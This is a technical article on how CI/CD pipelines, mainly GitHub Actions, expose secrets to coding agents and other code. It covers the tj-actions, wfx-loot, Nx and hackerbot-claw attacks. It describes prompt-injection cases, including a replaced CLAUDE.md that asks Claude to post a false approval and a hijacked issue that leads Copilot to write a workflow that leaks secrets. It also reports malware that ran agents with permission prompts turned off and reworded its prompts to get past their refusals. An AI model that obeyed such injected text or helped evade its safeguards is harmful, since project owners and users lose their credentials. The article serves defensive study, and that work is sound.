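# CI/CD pipeline secrets exposed to coding agents running in build environments

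## How a build pipeline hands out secrets and what an agent in it can read

Most software projects now build and release their code through a CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline, an automated process that tests, builds and publishes software when its code or repository changes. Publishing requires credentials, such as a deploy key that can change the code, a token for the registry from which users install packages, and a login to the cloud account where the software runs. Since 2025, many projects have also added a coding agent to the pipeline. A coding agent is a language model that can use tools to read files, run commands and act on a repository. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot.

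An agent in a build pipeline often has a modest task, such as reading and replying to a stranger's bug report. But text in the report can redirect the agent, which may have access to the pipeline's credentials. Most of the evidence about this danger comes from GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service. For *GitInject*, a 2026 study of attacks on agents in live pipelines, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues searched GitHub's public code in September 2026 and found roughly 30,300 pipeline files that referred to Anthropic's agent, 2,200 that referred to OpenAI's and 1,600 that referred to Google's. Whether a project with such a file is vulnerable depends on how its pipeline hands out credentials, and to whom.

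### One run, from trigger to finish

In GitHub Actions, a workflow is a file of instructions stored in the repository alongside the code. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) reprints a short one from Excalidraw, an open-source drawing program, that checks the size of the program's packaged code. Its trigger, the event that starts a run, is a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. GitHub assigns the workflow's single job to a runner, the machine that executes it. The job has two steps. The first copies the repository's code onto the runner, and then the second measures it. Each step calls an action, a reusable component. GitHub maintains the first action, and an outside developer maintains the second, which receives a credential from the workflow.

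GitHub creates a new credential, the GITHUB_TOKEN, for each job, so nobody has to store it. It works only for the repository that contains the workflow, and it expires when the job ends, or after six hours at most on GitHub's own machines. The workflow file sets its permissions, which can range from only reading the code to pushing commits and editing releases as a collaborator can.

A workflow that publishes software also needs secrets, which are credentials that a project has stored with GitHub for its workflows to use. A secret can belong to an organisation, which can share it among many repositories, to a single repository, or to an environment, which is a named deployment target such as "production". According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a run can read a secret only if the workflow explicitly includes it. GitHub reads organisation and repository secrets when it queues the run, but reads environment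 secrets only when a job that refers to the environment starts. Owners can therefore require a reviewer's approval before the job gets any of the environment's secrets.

A job may also be able to request a new credential while it runs. If the workflow grants permission, code in the job can request an OpenID Connect (OIDC) token from GitHub. The token is a signed, short-lived statement of which workflow is running, and outside services can grant access in exchange for it instead of requiring a stored password. GitHub recommends this for cloud accounts because the project can then stop storing long-lived cloud credentials.

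When the last step finishes, the runner reports its log and result, and the GITHUB_TOKEN stops working. Stored secrets keep working after the run, so a registry token that someone copied during it remains usable until it expires or its owner revokes it, which the owner has no reason to do before noticing the theft.

### What a step can reach on its machine

Workflow authors give a secret to a particular step, either as an input or as an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program. Other steps in the same job may also be able to reach the secret, because they all share one machine. GitHub's *Compromised runners* describes several ways hostile code on that machine can obtain it. A program can read its own environment variables, and a variable that the author sets for the whole job reaches every step. If the author writes the secret directly into a shell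 command, the runner saves the completed script to disk with the secret in it. The runner also holds secrets in memory. GitHub clears those that the workflow never refers to, but a determined attacker can harvest the others, along with the GITHUB_TOKEN.

Some credentials end up in files without the workflow's author putting them there. Isbarov and colleagues traced one successful attack to the action that copies a repository onto the runner, which is also the first step in Excalidraw's workflow. The action had written the GITHUB_TOKEN into the copied repository's Git configuration so that later Git commands could log in. The token was encoded in Base64, which anyone can reverse.

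Separate jobs are a much better boundary. GitHub's own runners give each job a clean, isolated virtual machine, so a registry token that only the publishing job uses is never present on the machine that runs the tests. This isolation is weaker when a project supplies its own runners, because one machine may serve many jobs and keep what earlier jobs left behind. GitHub advises that public repositories should almost never use such runners. Even jobs on clean machines can affect one another through shared caches, though GitHub has restricted this for runs that outsiders can influence (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026).

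To use a stolen secret elsewhere, an attacker has to move it off the runner, which security researchers call exfiltration. One way is through the run's log, which outsiders can read on a public repository. GitHub protects the log by masking, in which the runner searches the steps' output for the current job's secrets and blanks them out. According to an older edition of GitHub's guidance, this text search looks for a secret's exact value and common encodings of it, such as Base64. If a program prints a password in two separate pieces, neither piece matches the stored value and both appear in the log. Masking can also fail without an attacker. If a project stores a block of structured data containing several passwords as one secret, a program that prints just one of those passwords will not produce a match. A new credential that a program derives from a secret during the run will not match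 either, unless the workflow registers the new value for masking. GitHub says that masking "is not a true security boundary" and that its purpose is to prevent accidental disclosure.

Masking also does not apply to anything outside the log, such as a comment on an issue or a request to a server on the internet. GitHub's runners block connections to a list of cryptocurrency-mining pools and known malicious sites, but this does little against a server that an attacker has just rented. In its plans for securing Actions, GitHub (2026) listed unrestricted network access as a way for attackers to send credentials out. It has since built a firewall for runners, now in technical preview, that records outgoing traffic but does not yet block it.

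### Which runs a stranger can start

This is more worrying because people other than a project's maintainers can sometimes start a run. On a public repository, anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an issue (a bug report or request), comment on one, or propose a change, and a workflow can use any of these events as its trigger.

Outsiders usually work in a fork, a copy of the repository under their own account, and send a pull request from there. The ordinary pull_request trigger runs the workflow file with the proposed change merged in, so an outsider can rewrite the workflow itself. GitHub therefore withholds all stored secrets from these runs by default and issues a read-only GITHUB_TOKEN. In Excalidraw's case, an outsider who took over the size check would gain a token for reading code that is already public.

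The pull_request_target trigger responds to the same pull requests, but it takes the workflow from the receiving repository's default branch and gives the job that repository's secrets and a token with write access. A workflow that uses this trigger and then runs the pull request's code exposes those secrets, so GitHub scheduled a default block on the trigger in public repositories (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026).

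Issues and comments have no equivalent of the fork rule. A workflow that starts when someone opens an issue or posts a comment gets the repository's token, with whatever permissions the workflow sets, and every secret the workflow names. They are treated differently because the person who opens an issue submits text rather than code, and the workflow that handles the text is the project's own. This is safe as long as nothing in the workflow executes the text.

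*De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* (Fiedler and Larson, 2026) describes an April 2026 attack on elementary-data, a package on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. One of the project's workflows pasted the text of comments straight into a shell script, and an attacker posted a comment that the shell ran as commands. Those commands had access to a token that could write to the repository, so the attacker added a malicious file to the code and tagged it as a new release, which the project's automation then uploaded to PyPI. No agent was involved, and the mistake was a conventional one. The usual fix is to pass the comment to the script as data so that the shell never interprets it. That fix is not available when a language model reads the comment, because the model has to interpret the text to do its task.

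### The agent as a step

An agent appears in the workflow file as an ordinary step that calls an action, which starts the model. A workflow with such a step is called an agentic workflow. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, list the usual tasks: sorting incoming issues, reviewing pull requests, changing code, debugging failed tests and helping with releases. Of the 1,033 AI-assistance actions they collected, 160 were full agents, while 572 used a model without giving it the means to act. Depending on the action, an agent's tools let it read and edit files, run shell commands, call GitHub's API, post comments or apply labels.

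Those commands run on the job's runner, so they can generally reach whatever hostile code could reach there, unless the agent's maker or the workflow's author has restricted them. Some agents run their commands in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the machine. A sandbox that hides the environment variables may still leave a file readable. Isbarov and colleagues got the token from the Git configuration after sandbox and network limits had blocked three simpler attempts.

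Adding an agent to a pipeline almost always adds a stored secret, even to a project that had none. The model normally runs on its provider's servers, and the step needs the provider's API key to call it. This key remains valid after the run ends. GitHub doesn't give stored secrets to an ordinary pull_request run from a fork, so an agent that needs the key can't work there. Isbarov and colleagues met this problem in their experiments and switched Google's workflow from pull_request to pull_request_target so that the key would be available. A maintainer who wants an agent to review strangers' contributions has the same reason to give up GitHub's default protection.

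Prompt injection lets an outsider exploit this access. An attacker places text where the agent will read it, worded to pass as instructions, such as a paragraph at the end of a bug report that asks the agent to run a command and post the output. The text does not have to be valid code, unlike the comment that compromised elementary-data. *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about the security of language models, who explains that models cannot reliably rank instructions by their origin because "everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens". The maintainer's request and the stranger's bug report reach the model as one text. Newer models ignore many such attempts, and Isbarov and colleagues describe the leading ones as increasingly resistant to instructions in issues and pull requests. That resistance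 makes an attack less likely to succeed, but the secret remains on the machine.

In *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes the "lethal trifecta", his name for the three conditions that together let prompt injection lead to theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. An agent in a pipeline can easily meet all three. The runner's credentials are the private data, the issue or pull request is the untrusted content, and the agent can send the data out in a public comment. Removing any one condition should prevent the theft, but injected instructions can still lead an agent with no access to secrets to approve a bad change.

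### An agent that only labels issues

OpenAI's public repository for Codex had a workflow that sorted new issues, and Wang and colleagues use a simplified version of it as their main example. When someone opens an issue, a first job gives its title and body to Codex and asks it to suggest labels. A setting allows any GitHub user to start this job. A second job then applies the labels. The task itself looks harmless, since the agent only has to read a short text and choose labels for it.

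Suppose a smaller project does the same thing in one job and lets the agent apply the labels itself. The job needs the model provider's key, a GITHUB_TOKEN that can edit issues, and a tool for running commands. Suppose too that the author never narrowed the token's permissions, so it can also write to the code, and that no sandbox hides either credential from the agent. A stranger opens an issue whose text persuades the agent to look up both credentials and post them, slightly altered, in a comment. The agent leaks the credentials without changing any code, just by reading some values and writing a comment, which is roughly what its owner set it up to do.

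The stranger can now run up charges on the project's account with the model provider until someone revokes the key. The GITHUB_TOKEN lasts only until the job ends, but an attacker's server can receive it and use it within a fraction of a second, for instance to alter a release. The agent was told only to label issues, but that instruction doesn't limit the token, and anyone who holds it can do whatever its permissions allow. Saying that such an agent "only reads" therefore understates what it can do, because someone else can use any credential it can read.

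Splitting the work into two jobs, as OpenAI does, helps with part of this. A project can keep the permission to edit issues in the second job, on a machine where the agent never runs. But the model provider's key has to stay in the first job with the agent, and a script in the second job still acts on the agent's answer, whose wording a stranger may have chosen.

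## The tj-actions and wfx-loot thefts: what any code in a job can take

Every program in a job, including an agent, can reach credentials because it shares a machine with them. Two large thefts needed no agent. In March 2025, an attacker altered an action that thousands of projects trusted. In November 2026, an attacker used stolen GitHub accounts to alter projects' own pipelines.

### The action that printed secrets

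The action tj-actions/changed-files lists the files that a pull request or commit changes. More than 23,000 repositories used it, according to *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (Gil, Hahami et al.), an investigation by the security company Palo Alto Networks. On 14 March 2025, an attacker with write access to the action's repository added a malicious commit and moved the action's version tags to point to it. *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised* (Esler, 2025) puts the number of tags at 361. Every workflow that then called the action by one of those tags ran the attacker's script.

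Listing changed files doesn't require a registry token or a cloud login, so a workflow has no reason to pass either to this action, but the script took them anyway. The security company Mondoo explains that the script read the memory of the Runner Worker, the process that executes a job's steps, and printed the secrets it found to the build log. A step can do this on GitHub's Linux runners because its commands can run with administrator rights, which let them read other programs' memory.

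Masking did not keep the secrets out of the log. *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, reports that the secrets could appear there encoded twice in Base64, which masking's text search does not match. On a public repository, anyone could copy the text from the log and decode it twice. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the compromise as CVE-2025-30066.

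The compromised action was off GitHub by the next day, and version 46.0.1 later fixed it. Secrets already in logs were still exposed, so CISA told owners to find and replace them immediately.

### Why the tags could move

A workflow usually names an action and a version, such as v39. In Git, the system that stores the code, a version tag is a label attached to a commit, and anyone with write access to the repository can move it to a different commit. The runner looks up the tag each time a job starts and downloads the commit it points to. The projects that used changed-files therefore ran a different program under the same v39 tag, with no change in their own workflow files to review.

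A workflow can instead identify the commit by its full hash, a 40-character string that Git calculates from the commit's contents. Any change to the commit produces a different hash, so an attacker who takes over the action's repository can't change what the workflow runs. Developers call this pinning, and Gil and colleagues recommend it for all third-party actions. GitGuardian, a company that searches code for leaked credentials, found that only 30% of the references to changed-files it examined were pinned in March 2025.

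Pinning guarantees that the code stays the same but doesn't establish who wrote it. GitHub makes commits from a fork available through the original repository, so a hash that seems to belong to a well-known action may point to a stranger's commit. The attacker prepared malicious commits in forks this way. A project that accepts a new hash without reviewing the code could pin itself to one of them.

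Pinning an action also leaves the actions it calls unpinned if it refers to them by tag. Someone can still move those tags, and the workflow's author may not know the inner actions exist. The attacker got into changed-files through a nested call of this kind.

### Back to SpotBugs, and a first attempt on Coinbase

Gil and colleagues traced the attack backwards from the moved tags. The attacker had moved them with a personal access token, which lets its holder act as a particular user in every repository it covers. The token belonged to a tj-actions bot account and was stored as a secret in the project's own pipeline. That pipeline also ran an action that called reviewdog/action-setup, a component from a different project. For just under two hours on 11 March, the attacker kept that component's v1 tag pointed at malicious code, which stole the bot's token. The reviewdog compromise is catalogued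 separately as CVE-2025-30154.

To move the v1 tag, the attacker had needed another personal access token, which belonged to a reviewdog maintainer. This maintainer also worked on SpotBugs, a tool that looks for bugs in Java programs, whose repository held the token as a secret. The attacker stole it by pushing a new workflow to the SpotBugs repository, on a branch that existed for one second. The workflow gathered all the repository's secrets, encrypted them so that only the attacker could read them, and saved them as a file for download.

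The attacker pushed this workflow from a throwaway account, which had write access because the attacker had used a SpotBugs maintainer's token to invite it into the project two minutes earlier. The attacker had held that personal token since December 2024. The maintainer had put it into a workflow in a smaller SpotBugs repository to get around a technical problem with the pipeline. That workflow used pull_request_target, so a stranger's pull request could run code with access to the token.

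One maintainer's workaround let the attacker move through three projects to an action with 23,000 users. Each theft made the next possible because the stolen secrets included a token that could write to another repository. A GITHUB_TOKEN would have been much less useful to the attacker because it is confined to one repository and one job.

The attacker first used the access to changed-files against a single target, agentkit, a public toolkit from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase that lets AI agents make blockchain transactions. Agentkit's pipeline had started using changed-files on 7 March. A week later, at 15:10 UTC, the pipeline ran a version of the action written for that repository and leaked a token with write permissions. An outside researcher warned Coinbase, and a maintainer deleted the workflow at 16:37. Coinbase told Gil and colleagues that the attack had not damaged agentkit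 or anything else the company owned.

Twenty minutes after that deletion, the attacker moved all the tags, which made thousands of projects print their secrets in public. Researchers noticed the same day. The attacker had spent months hiding their traces, so it is hard to see why they did this, and Gil and colleagues list it among the questions they could not answer.

### 218 repositories out of 23,000

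The action was used by 23,000 projects, and early reports counted all of them as affected. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* gives figures from Endor Labs, another security company, which checked what had happened in the logs. Endor Labs found 5,416 repositories that referred to the action. Of these, 614 ran the affected workflow during the attack, and 218 printed secrets in their logs. Those 218 are just under 1% of the 23,000, but more than a third of the repositories that ran the workflow.

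GitGuardian counted workflows instead of repositories and found a similar pattern. Of the 1,104 workflows that ran during the attack, 276 showed signs of exploitation. According to SC Media's *GitHub Action supply chain attack less impactful than thought*, most of the leaked secrets were GitHub tokens that expire within 24 hours, but some repositories exposed Docker, npm and AWS credentials, which had no such limit.

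Pinning explains part of the gap between 614 and 218, and Endor Labs adds that some of the runs happened before the attacker moved the tags. Luck accounts for much of the rest. The attack lasted less than a day, and many projects didn't run a build in that time. The script also printed the secrets to the log instead of sending them to a server, so in a private repository only people with access to the log could see them. Nothing on the runner itself would have stopped a script from sending those secrets to the attacker.

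### wfx-loot: stolen accounts in place of a poisoned action

The attacker in the campaign that began on 10 November 2026 did send the secrets out. The security company Aikido discovered the campaign and described it in *wfx-loot campaign pushes CI secret stealer to tens of thousands of repositories*. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* explains how it worked. The attacker had valid credentials for real developer and bot accounts and used them as their owners would, so there was no flaw in GitHub to repair.

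The attacker first opened a harmless test pull request in each repository that an account could write to. If the token's permissions and the repository's settings allowed it, the attacker then pushed a script of about 1,500 lines that collected the repository's secrets, the contents of the runner's memory, and any cloud or SSH credentials on the machine. The script also took tokens for AI services, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The attacker usually reversed the change and deleted the record of the run within a minute, often leaving no trace except a missing number in the list of runs.

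*wfx-loot* (Bailey, 2026) reports that Aikido counted 4,837 compromised accounts, 61,764 repositories that received the test and at least 1,835 where the stealer ran. An earlier count put the last figure at 1,806. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the attacker pushed the stealer into tens of thousands of repositories, but that figure fits the number that received the test. SafeDep, which sells software supply-chain security tools, found malicious commits in the default branches of 8,093 public repositories, according to *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (The Hacker News, 2026).

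The stealer therefore ran in about 3% of the repositories that the attacker tested. That figure is weak evidence of how well the other 97% were defended. In most of them, the attacker pushed nothing after the test, or the repository's settings or the account's permissions kept the stealer from running. These counts cover public repositories only. Even a test pull request alone means that someone else holds a working credential for the account. About 90% of the test pull requests were still open two days into the campaign, so most owners had probably not noticed them.

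How the attacker got the credentials is still unclear. StepSecurity linked 173 of the test pull requests to tokens that GitHub had issued to an app from Fly.io, a hosting company, but found no evidence of a breach at Fly.io. For most of the activity, the attacker used other credentials, such as personal access tokens.

### How a write token becomes every secret

Nobody could use these stolen tokens to read a repository's secrets directly, because GitHub doesn't display a secret again once it's saved, even to the repository's owner. But a workflow can access any of the repository's secrets by name, and anyone who can push a workflow file can choose which ones it accesses.

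An October 2026 campaign called GhostAction followed this route directly. According to The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026), the attacker read existing workflow files to learn the names of the secrets, then committed a new workflow, disguised as a security audit, that requested all of them and exfiltrated them. The attacker used one stolen account to push this file to 318 repositories in 16 minutes.

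GitHub's restrictions on pull requests from forks don't help here, because GitHub treats a branch pushed inside the repository as the project's own work. A rule requiring review before merging would not have prevented the SpotBugs theft either, because a branch that nobody reviewed or merged was enough. In wfx-loot, some of the stolen bot accounts had permission to bypass such rules, and Zorz reports that the stealer also forged passing test results to satisfy them.

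GitHub separates permission to change workflow files from permission to change other code. A token that can change only the other code is somewhat less dangerous, but it is still dangerous because pipelines run that code. In 771 of the repositories that SafeDep counted, the attacker left the workflows unchanged and added a command that npm, the package manager for JavaScript, runs whenever someone installs the project's dependencies. StepSecurity also found the stealer pasted into shell scripts that pipelines were already running. Code planted this way can take only what the existing workflow gives that job, whereas an attacker who adds a new workflow can request everything. The difference may not matter much for a job that publishes releases.

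Tokens that can only read the code, comment on issues or apply labels lack this power because they can't plant anything in the code. The GITHUB_TOKEN falls in between. Even with write access to the code, it can't change workflow files, and a push made with it doesn't normally start a new run. But a script altered with it may run the next time a maintainer pushes a change, and in the elementary-data attack a GITHUB_TOKEN with write access was enough to get a malicious release published. Gil and colleagues point out that in older repositories this token has read and write access by default unless the workflow's author restricts it.

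An environment secret that requires a reviewer's approval is harder to reach than an ordinary repository secret, even for someone who can push a workflow file.

A personal access token is the most valuable of these credentials because it can cover many repositories. In wfx-loot, 10,431 of the test pull requests went to repositories that the compromised account did not own but could write to as a collaborator or organisation member. A project's secrets are therefore only as safe as the least secure account with write access, which may well be an unmonitored bot.

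Revoking the stolen token and replacing the secrets may not end the attacker's access. When the stealer got into a cloud account, it tried to create new ways to get in, such as long-lived AWS keys and Azure credentials that let workflows in the compromised repository sign in. These keep working after the owner replaces every original secret. Even a credential that expires in minutes can do lasting harm if it has permission to create others.

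### Gheist, Testmetest and assistant configuration files

wfx-loot followed two other campaigns that relied on stolen developer credentials. McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Gheist*, recovered more than 13,500 branches that one attacker had planted from over 850 accounts since 15 September. Each branch contained a workflow that tried to print the repository's secrets in its own log. The attacker downloaded the log through GitHub's API and deleted the run seconds later. Because the secrets travelled only through GitHub, a firewall that blocked unfamiliar servers would have made no difference. A recent GitHub control did stop the thefts in public repositories, though Gheist still succeeded in some private ones. The control did not keep wfx-loot from running in at least 1,835 public repositories the following month.

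Smith (2026), in *Two GitHub Campaigns, One Weak Point*, treats Testmetest as a separate campaign and argues that it and Gheist exposed blind spots in the configuration of AI coding assistants. These assistants load settings from files in the repository, and some of the settings can run commands. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* documents how an earlier worm, Miasma, added commands to the configuration files of seven tools, including Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor, so that opening the folder or installing its dependencies could start the same malicious program. The assistant's software ran the command itself, so the attack didn't depend on manipulating a model's output. An attacker with a stolen write token can therefore target the people who work on a project as well as its pipeline.

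### The same reach, directed by text

An unrestricted agent step has the same access as the changed-files action had. If its token can push code, whoever controls the agent may be able to use that token to obtain other secrets, as the attackers did in these campaigns.

An attacker can need much less access to take control of an agent. The tj-actions attacker needed stolen tokens from three projects to put hostile code into other people's jobs, and the wfx-loot attacker needed thousands of compromised accounts. If an agent answers public issues and can run commands, a stranger needs only a GitHub account and some text to reach it. The model may not follow instructions in that text. The changed-files action had no such defence, but it isn't a dependable one.

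Pinning also helps less with agents. A project should pin the action that starts its agent to a full commit hash, because that keeps an attacker from replacing the agent's software. But the agent's behaviour also depends on the issue or pull request it reads. That text is new on every run, and a stranger may have written it.

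## The pull_request_target trigger: a stranger's pull request run with the repository's secrets

The tj-actions theft began when a stranger's pull request ran code in a SpotBugs workflow that used the pull_request_target trigger. Attackers have exploited the same trigger in many projects since.

### A labelling tool one line from danger

GitHub made the pull_request_target trigger for chores that outside contributions create, such as labelling a pull request or posting a status check. These chores need write access, so GitHub trusts a pull_request_target run as much as one a collaborator starts by pushing code.

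This is safe as long as the job doesn't run any of the contributor's code. The checkout action copies the project's default branch onto the runner unless the workflow specifies another.

Some workflow authors want to test the contribution with tests that need a secret, such as a password for a private package registry, so they tell the checkout action to copy the contributor's branch instead. Copying the files is harmless by itself, but the next step runs a test command defined in those files. Installing the branch's dependencies can also run the contributor's commands. Security researchers call the resulting attack a "pwn request". Fiedler and Larson, who have been removing these triggers from the Python Software Foundation's repositories, point out that the safe and unsafe versions differ by one line.

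| | Safe: label the pull request | Unsafe: test the pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | pull_request_target | pull_request_target |
| Code on the runner | The project's default branch, or none | The contributor's branch |
| Next step | The project's own script adds a label | The test command runs the contributor's files |
| Credentials in the job | A token that can edit pull requests | The repository's token and the secrets the tests need |

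A workflow can also be vulnerable without copying any of the contributor's files. For example, elementary-data's workflow pasted comments into a shell script. GitHub fills in the placeholders in a workflow's shell commands before the shell starts, so a pull request's title can become part of a command. Attackers have also used branch names and filenames this way, since contributors choose those too.

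### Nx: from a title check to the publishing token

Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects, is installed about 6 million times a week. On 21 August 2025, its maintainers merged a workflow that checked the format of pull request titles. It used pull_request_target and printed each title with a shell command. Someone described the flaw on X that evening, and the maintainers removed the workflow the next day. According to their advisory, reprinted in OSV's *MAL-2025-41436* (2025), they did not think the workflow could expose any secrets, because its job had none.

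But the job did have a GITHUB_TOKEN that could write to the repository. In *S1ngularity*, Nx's account of the attack, Strumpflohner explains that the repository still used GitHub's old default of read and write access, which GitHub had dropped for new repositories in February 2023.

The maintainers had removed the workflow from the main branch only. At the time, pull_request_target used the workflow file from the branch a pull request targeted, and an outsider could choose that branch. On 24 August, an attacker put shell commands in the title of a pull request and opened it against an outdated branch that still had the title check.

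Branch protection kept the stolen GITHUB_TOKEN from changing the main branch, but the attacker could still use it to create other branches and start workflows. Nx published packages through a separate workflow that had access to the project's npm token. Maintainers could start this workflow by hand, and programs could start it through GitHub's API. Nx had restricted it to its own team, but the stolen GITHUB_TOKEN counted as the team's. The attacker used the GITHUB_TOKEN to create a branch with an altered build script and started the publishing workflow on that branch. The script then sent the npm token to an outside server.

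Two days later, the attacker used the npm token to publish malicious versions of Nx, which stayed on npm for about four hours. These versions lacked provenance, a signed record of the pipeline that built a package. Its absence helped the maintainers work out that the packages had not come from their pipeline, but npm installs packages without provenance.

Nx has since replaced its npm token with trusted publishing, in which the pipeline proves its identity to npm for each release. A person must also approve each release with a second login factor. Without that approval, an attacker who could start the publishing workflow with an altered script might publish from inside the run without stealing a token. GitHub Security Lab found the old workflow on two more branches after Nx had fixed the default branch, though the new publishing rules limited what an attacker could gain from it.

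### What the Nx malware did with victims' agents

Installing a malicious version ran a script that collected environment variables and GitHub and npm tokens, then posted them in a public repository under the victim's account. Some victims had no project that used Nx. Opening the VS Code editor with an Nx extension installed was enough to run the script, because the extension downloaded the latest version of the package to check the version number.

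The script also looked for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q on the victim's machine. It started any agent it found with permission prompts turned off and asked it to list files that might be worth stealing. The security company Wiz studied data leaked from over a thousand victims. In the sample described in Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, about half the victims had at least one of the agents, usually Claude.

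The agents weren't very useful to the attacker. Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests, and refusals appeared when the attacker reworded the prompt to describe a penetration test (an authorised attack on one's own systems). Default limits on which folders Gemini could search stopped almost a quarter of its runs. In many other cases, the agent searched only the Nx package's own folder and found nothing sensitive. Under a quarter of the searches succeeded, and the 20,000 files they yielded contained fewer than 100 unique valid secrets. The whole first phase of the attack leaked more than 2,000 secrets, so ordinary code stole most of them.

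Attackers then used the stolen GitHub tokens to make over 6,700 private repositories public, and Wiz found thousands more valid credentials in them.

### hackerbot-claw

In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began finding and exploiting workflows with these flaws. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, and BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* reports that the attacker used an AI agent called OpenClaw to find targets. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026) warned open-source maintainers about the campaign on 1 March. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) examined seven of the targets, including projects from Microsoft, the monitoring company Datadog and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source infrastructure software.

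| Target | Run started by | What the attacker supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | pull_request_target | A program in the pull request | Token with write access stolen |
| Trivy | pull_request_target | An altered setup action | Personal access token stolen, repository taken over |
| RustPython | pull_request_target | A branch name | Shell ran part of it, main payload failed |
| ambient-code | pull_request_target | Instructions for a coding agent | Agent refused |
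| Akri (CNCF) | Comment | A script in the pull request | Code ran |
| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | Comment | A branch name | Code probably ran |
| Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner | Comment | A filename | Code ran, harmless commit pushed |

Sharma's article gives the number of successes as four, five and six in different places. Code certainly ran as the attacker intended on four targets, and the totals differ depending on how one counts Microsoft and RustPython.

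The attacker could easily try again after a failed attempt. The account opened six pull requests in 18 hours against awesome-go, a popular list of software written in Go. The first four failed, but the last two ran the attacker's code.

Trivy, a widely used security scanner from Aqua Security, fared worst. Its workflow had access to a personal access token, which the attacker used to push a commit directly to the repository 19 minutes after the malicious run. The attacker then made the repository private, deleted years of releases and published a suspicious version of Trivy's editor extension. In March, attackers published malicious releases of two Python packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx, after an exploited Trivy dependency exposed an API token. According to Fiedler and Larson, StepSecurity traced that compromise of Trivy to a pull_request_target workflow exploited three weeks earlier.

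Datadog lost much less, although its workflow also had a token that could write to the repository. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, in *When an AI agent came knocking*, explain that organisation-wide rules stopped the token from changing the main branch or any release tag, and that the job contained no critical secrets. The attacker pushed only a new branch with a harmless commit.

Datadog also uses a language model to check incoming pull requests for malicious code. The model flagged the attacker's first pull request 33 seconds after it was opened, but the workflow had run the attacker's command 16 seconds earlier. That command happened to fail. A second pull request succeeded 18 minutes later, before anyone had fixed the workflow.

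### When the target was an agent

ambient-code used Claude Code to review every pull request automatically. Any GitHub user could start the workflow, which copied the contributor's branch. An attacker replaced CLAUDE.md, the project instructions file that Claude Code loads, with text telling the agent to commit a change and post a false approval. Claude refused, warned the maintainers and recommended rejecting the pull request. It also refused a second version disguised as ordinary review guidelines.

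The workflow had a defence besides Claude's detection, although Sharma calls the detection the only one that held in the campaign. The workflow let Claude read pull requests, list issues and post comments, but not edit files or run Git commands. If Claude had been fooled, it could still have posted the false approval, but it could not have committed the change with those tools.

The attacker also opened two issues in Datadog's main repository, where Claude assigns new issues to teams. In them, the attacker asked Claude to label every open issue and to edit the file that lists who must review changes. The issues referred to some of the defensive instructions in Datadog's prompt, so the attacker had apparently read them. Claude refused both times, and Hamsen and colleagues found that the job it ran in had no sensitive secrets.

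These refusals are encouraging, but the attacker tried only four texts. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests, in which an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of at least one success against Claude Opus 4.6. The chance was 40.7% against the older Sonnet 4.5, and 58.4% against the smaller Haiku 4.5 with only ten attempts. An automated attacker can easily make 100 attempts across many repositories.

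### Copilot writes the vulnerable workflow

An agent can also create this kind of flaw. In May 2025, GitHub released a preview of a Copilot agent that takes on an issue, writes the code and opens a pull request. Security researcher Adnan Khan found in *Copilot or Coconspirator* that a stranger could use the agent to obtain a repository's secrets.

Khan first opened a reasonable feature request. When a maintainer assigned it to Copilot, Khan could edit the issue in the few seconds before the agent read it, adding, inside a web link, a request for a new workflow. Khan could then restore the original text and delete the edit history. The maintainer, who had approved a harmless request, had no chance to see the altered version before the agent read it.

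Copilot wrote the requested workflow, which used pull_request_target and passed secrets to an action that Khan controlled. Copilot saved its work to a branch inside the repository, where workflows can use the repository's secrets.

GitHub required a maintainer to approve any workflow run that Copilot started, but the rule didn't cover runs that other people started. Khan could open a pull request against Copilot's branch from another account, and GitHub would run the new workflow without approval. As in the Nx attack, this worked because the trigger accepted a workflow from a branch that the outsider chose.

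Within two days of Khan's report, GitHub stopped pull requests against Copilot's branches from starting pull_request_target workflows. In July it fixed the flaw that had allowed the last-second edit. A second problem that Khan reported in May was still present on 2 December 2025, and Khan has not published its details. Copilot can still write an unsafe workflow if someone asks for one, so a maintainer has to read the workflow before approving it. Khan expects some developers to tire of these approvals and automate them.

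### What GitHub changed

GitHub made a broader repair on 8 December 2025. According to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), the trigger now always takes the workflow from the default branch, so deleting a vulnerable workflow from that branch is enough to disable it. This change would have stopped the Nx attack, but it did not protect the hackerbot-claw targets two months later because their default branches still contained vulnerable workflows.

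In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released version 7 of the checkout action, which by default refuses to fetch the code from a fork's pull request in a pull_request_target run. GitHub scheduled the same protection for older supported versions in July. Workflows that referred to the action by a major version, such as v4, would get it automatically, but those pinned to a full commit hash, as is usually advised, would need a manual update.

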